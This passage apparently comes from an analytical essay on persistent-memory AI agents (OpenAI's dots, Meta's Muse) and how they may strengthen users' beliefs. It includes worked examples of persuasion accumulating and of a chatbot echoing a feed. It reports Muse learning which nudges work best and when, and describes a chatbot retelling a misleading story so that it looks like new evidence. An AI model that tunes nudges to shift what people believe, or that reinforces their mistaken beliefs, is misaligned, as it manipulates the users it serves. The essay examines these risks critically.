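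More frequent contact also leaves less time for effects to fade. Suppose each contact raises her certainty by 4 points, and half of any gain disappears in a week. With one contact a week, the total gain can't exceed 8 points. With one a day, about 91% of the gain remains each time, and the limit is

4 ÷ (1 − 0.5^(1/7)) ≈ 42 points

A short card would probably have less effect than a conversation, so the real difference may be smaller.

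OpenAI has since introduced dots, agents that keep working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), they became available to some subscribers on 29 September and began texting some American users unprompted on 28 October. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that they can review connected apps and run scheduled checks. On 2 December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced their release to Plus subscribers worldwide. Its examples are mostly errands, such as noticing that an internet bill has gone up or looking for apartments, which give a dot little opportunity to strengthen anyone's beliefs.

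Meta's Muse learns more explicitly how to influence its user's behaviour. According to TIME, it updates its records every hour, analyses the day's conversations each night and infers goals that people haven't mentioned. It also records which prompts work. One example in its instructions is "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". This resembles a feed learning from clicks, except that Muse can also write the next prompt.

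Muse agents send anonymised lessons to Meta, including when nudges are most persuasive, and Meta uses them to improve the product for everyone. A Meta spokesperson did not dispute TIME's findings and said Muse remembers things to be helpful. Meta also says it doesn't share the data with its advertising system. Muse's instructions show what it is supposed to do, but not whether it changes what people believe.

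Meta is also bringing the assistant into its social apps. *Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram* (Bell, 2026) reports that Instagram will prompt people to use Muse to sort their saved content. TechRadar's *Meta's Muse just slipped into some Instagram users DMs* describes a version in private messages that helps people catch up on memes and draws on their activity. *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reported in June that Meta would soon use data from other businesses to personalise people's home feeds and its chatbot's replies. People can turn off this personalisation, but Meta will still collect the data.

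When the same record shapes a feed and a chatbot, their agreement can look like independent confirmation. Suppose Ruth is 50% sure that flu shots are dangerous, and her feed shows her the nurse's story, which justifies raising her estimate to 60%. She then asks the chatbot about side effects, and it retells the story in different words. If she treats the retelling as new evidence, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 a second time and ends up 69% sure. A feed that also drew on her conversations could then use her question to find more videos like the first. But if she showed the chatbot the nurse's video and asked whether it was typical, an accurate answer could correct the impression the feed had given her.
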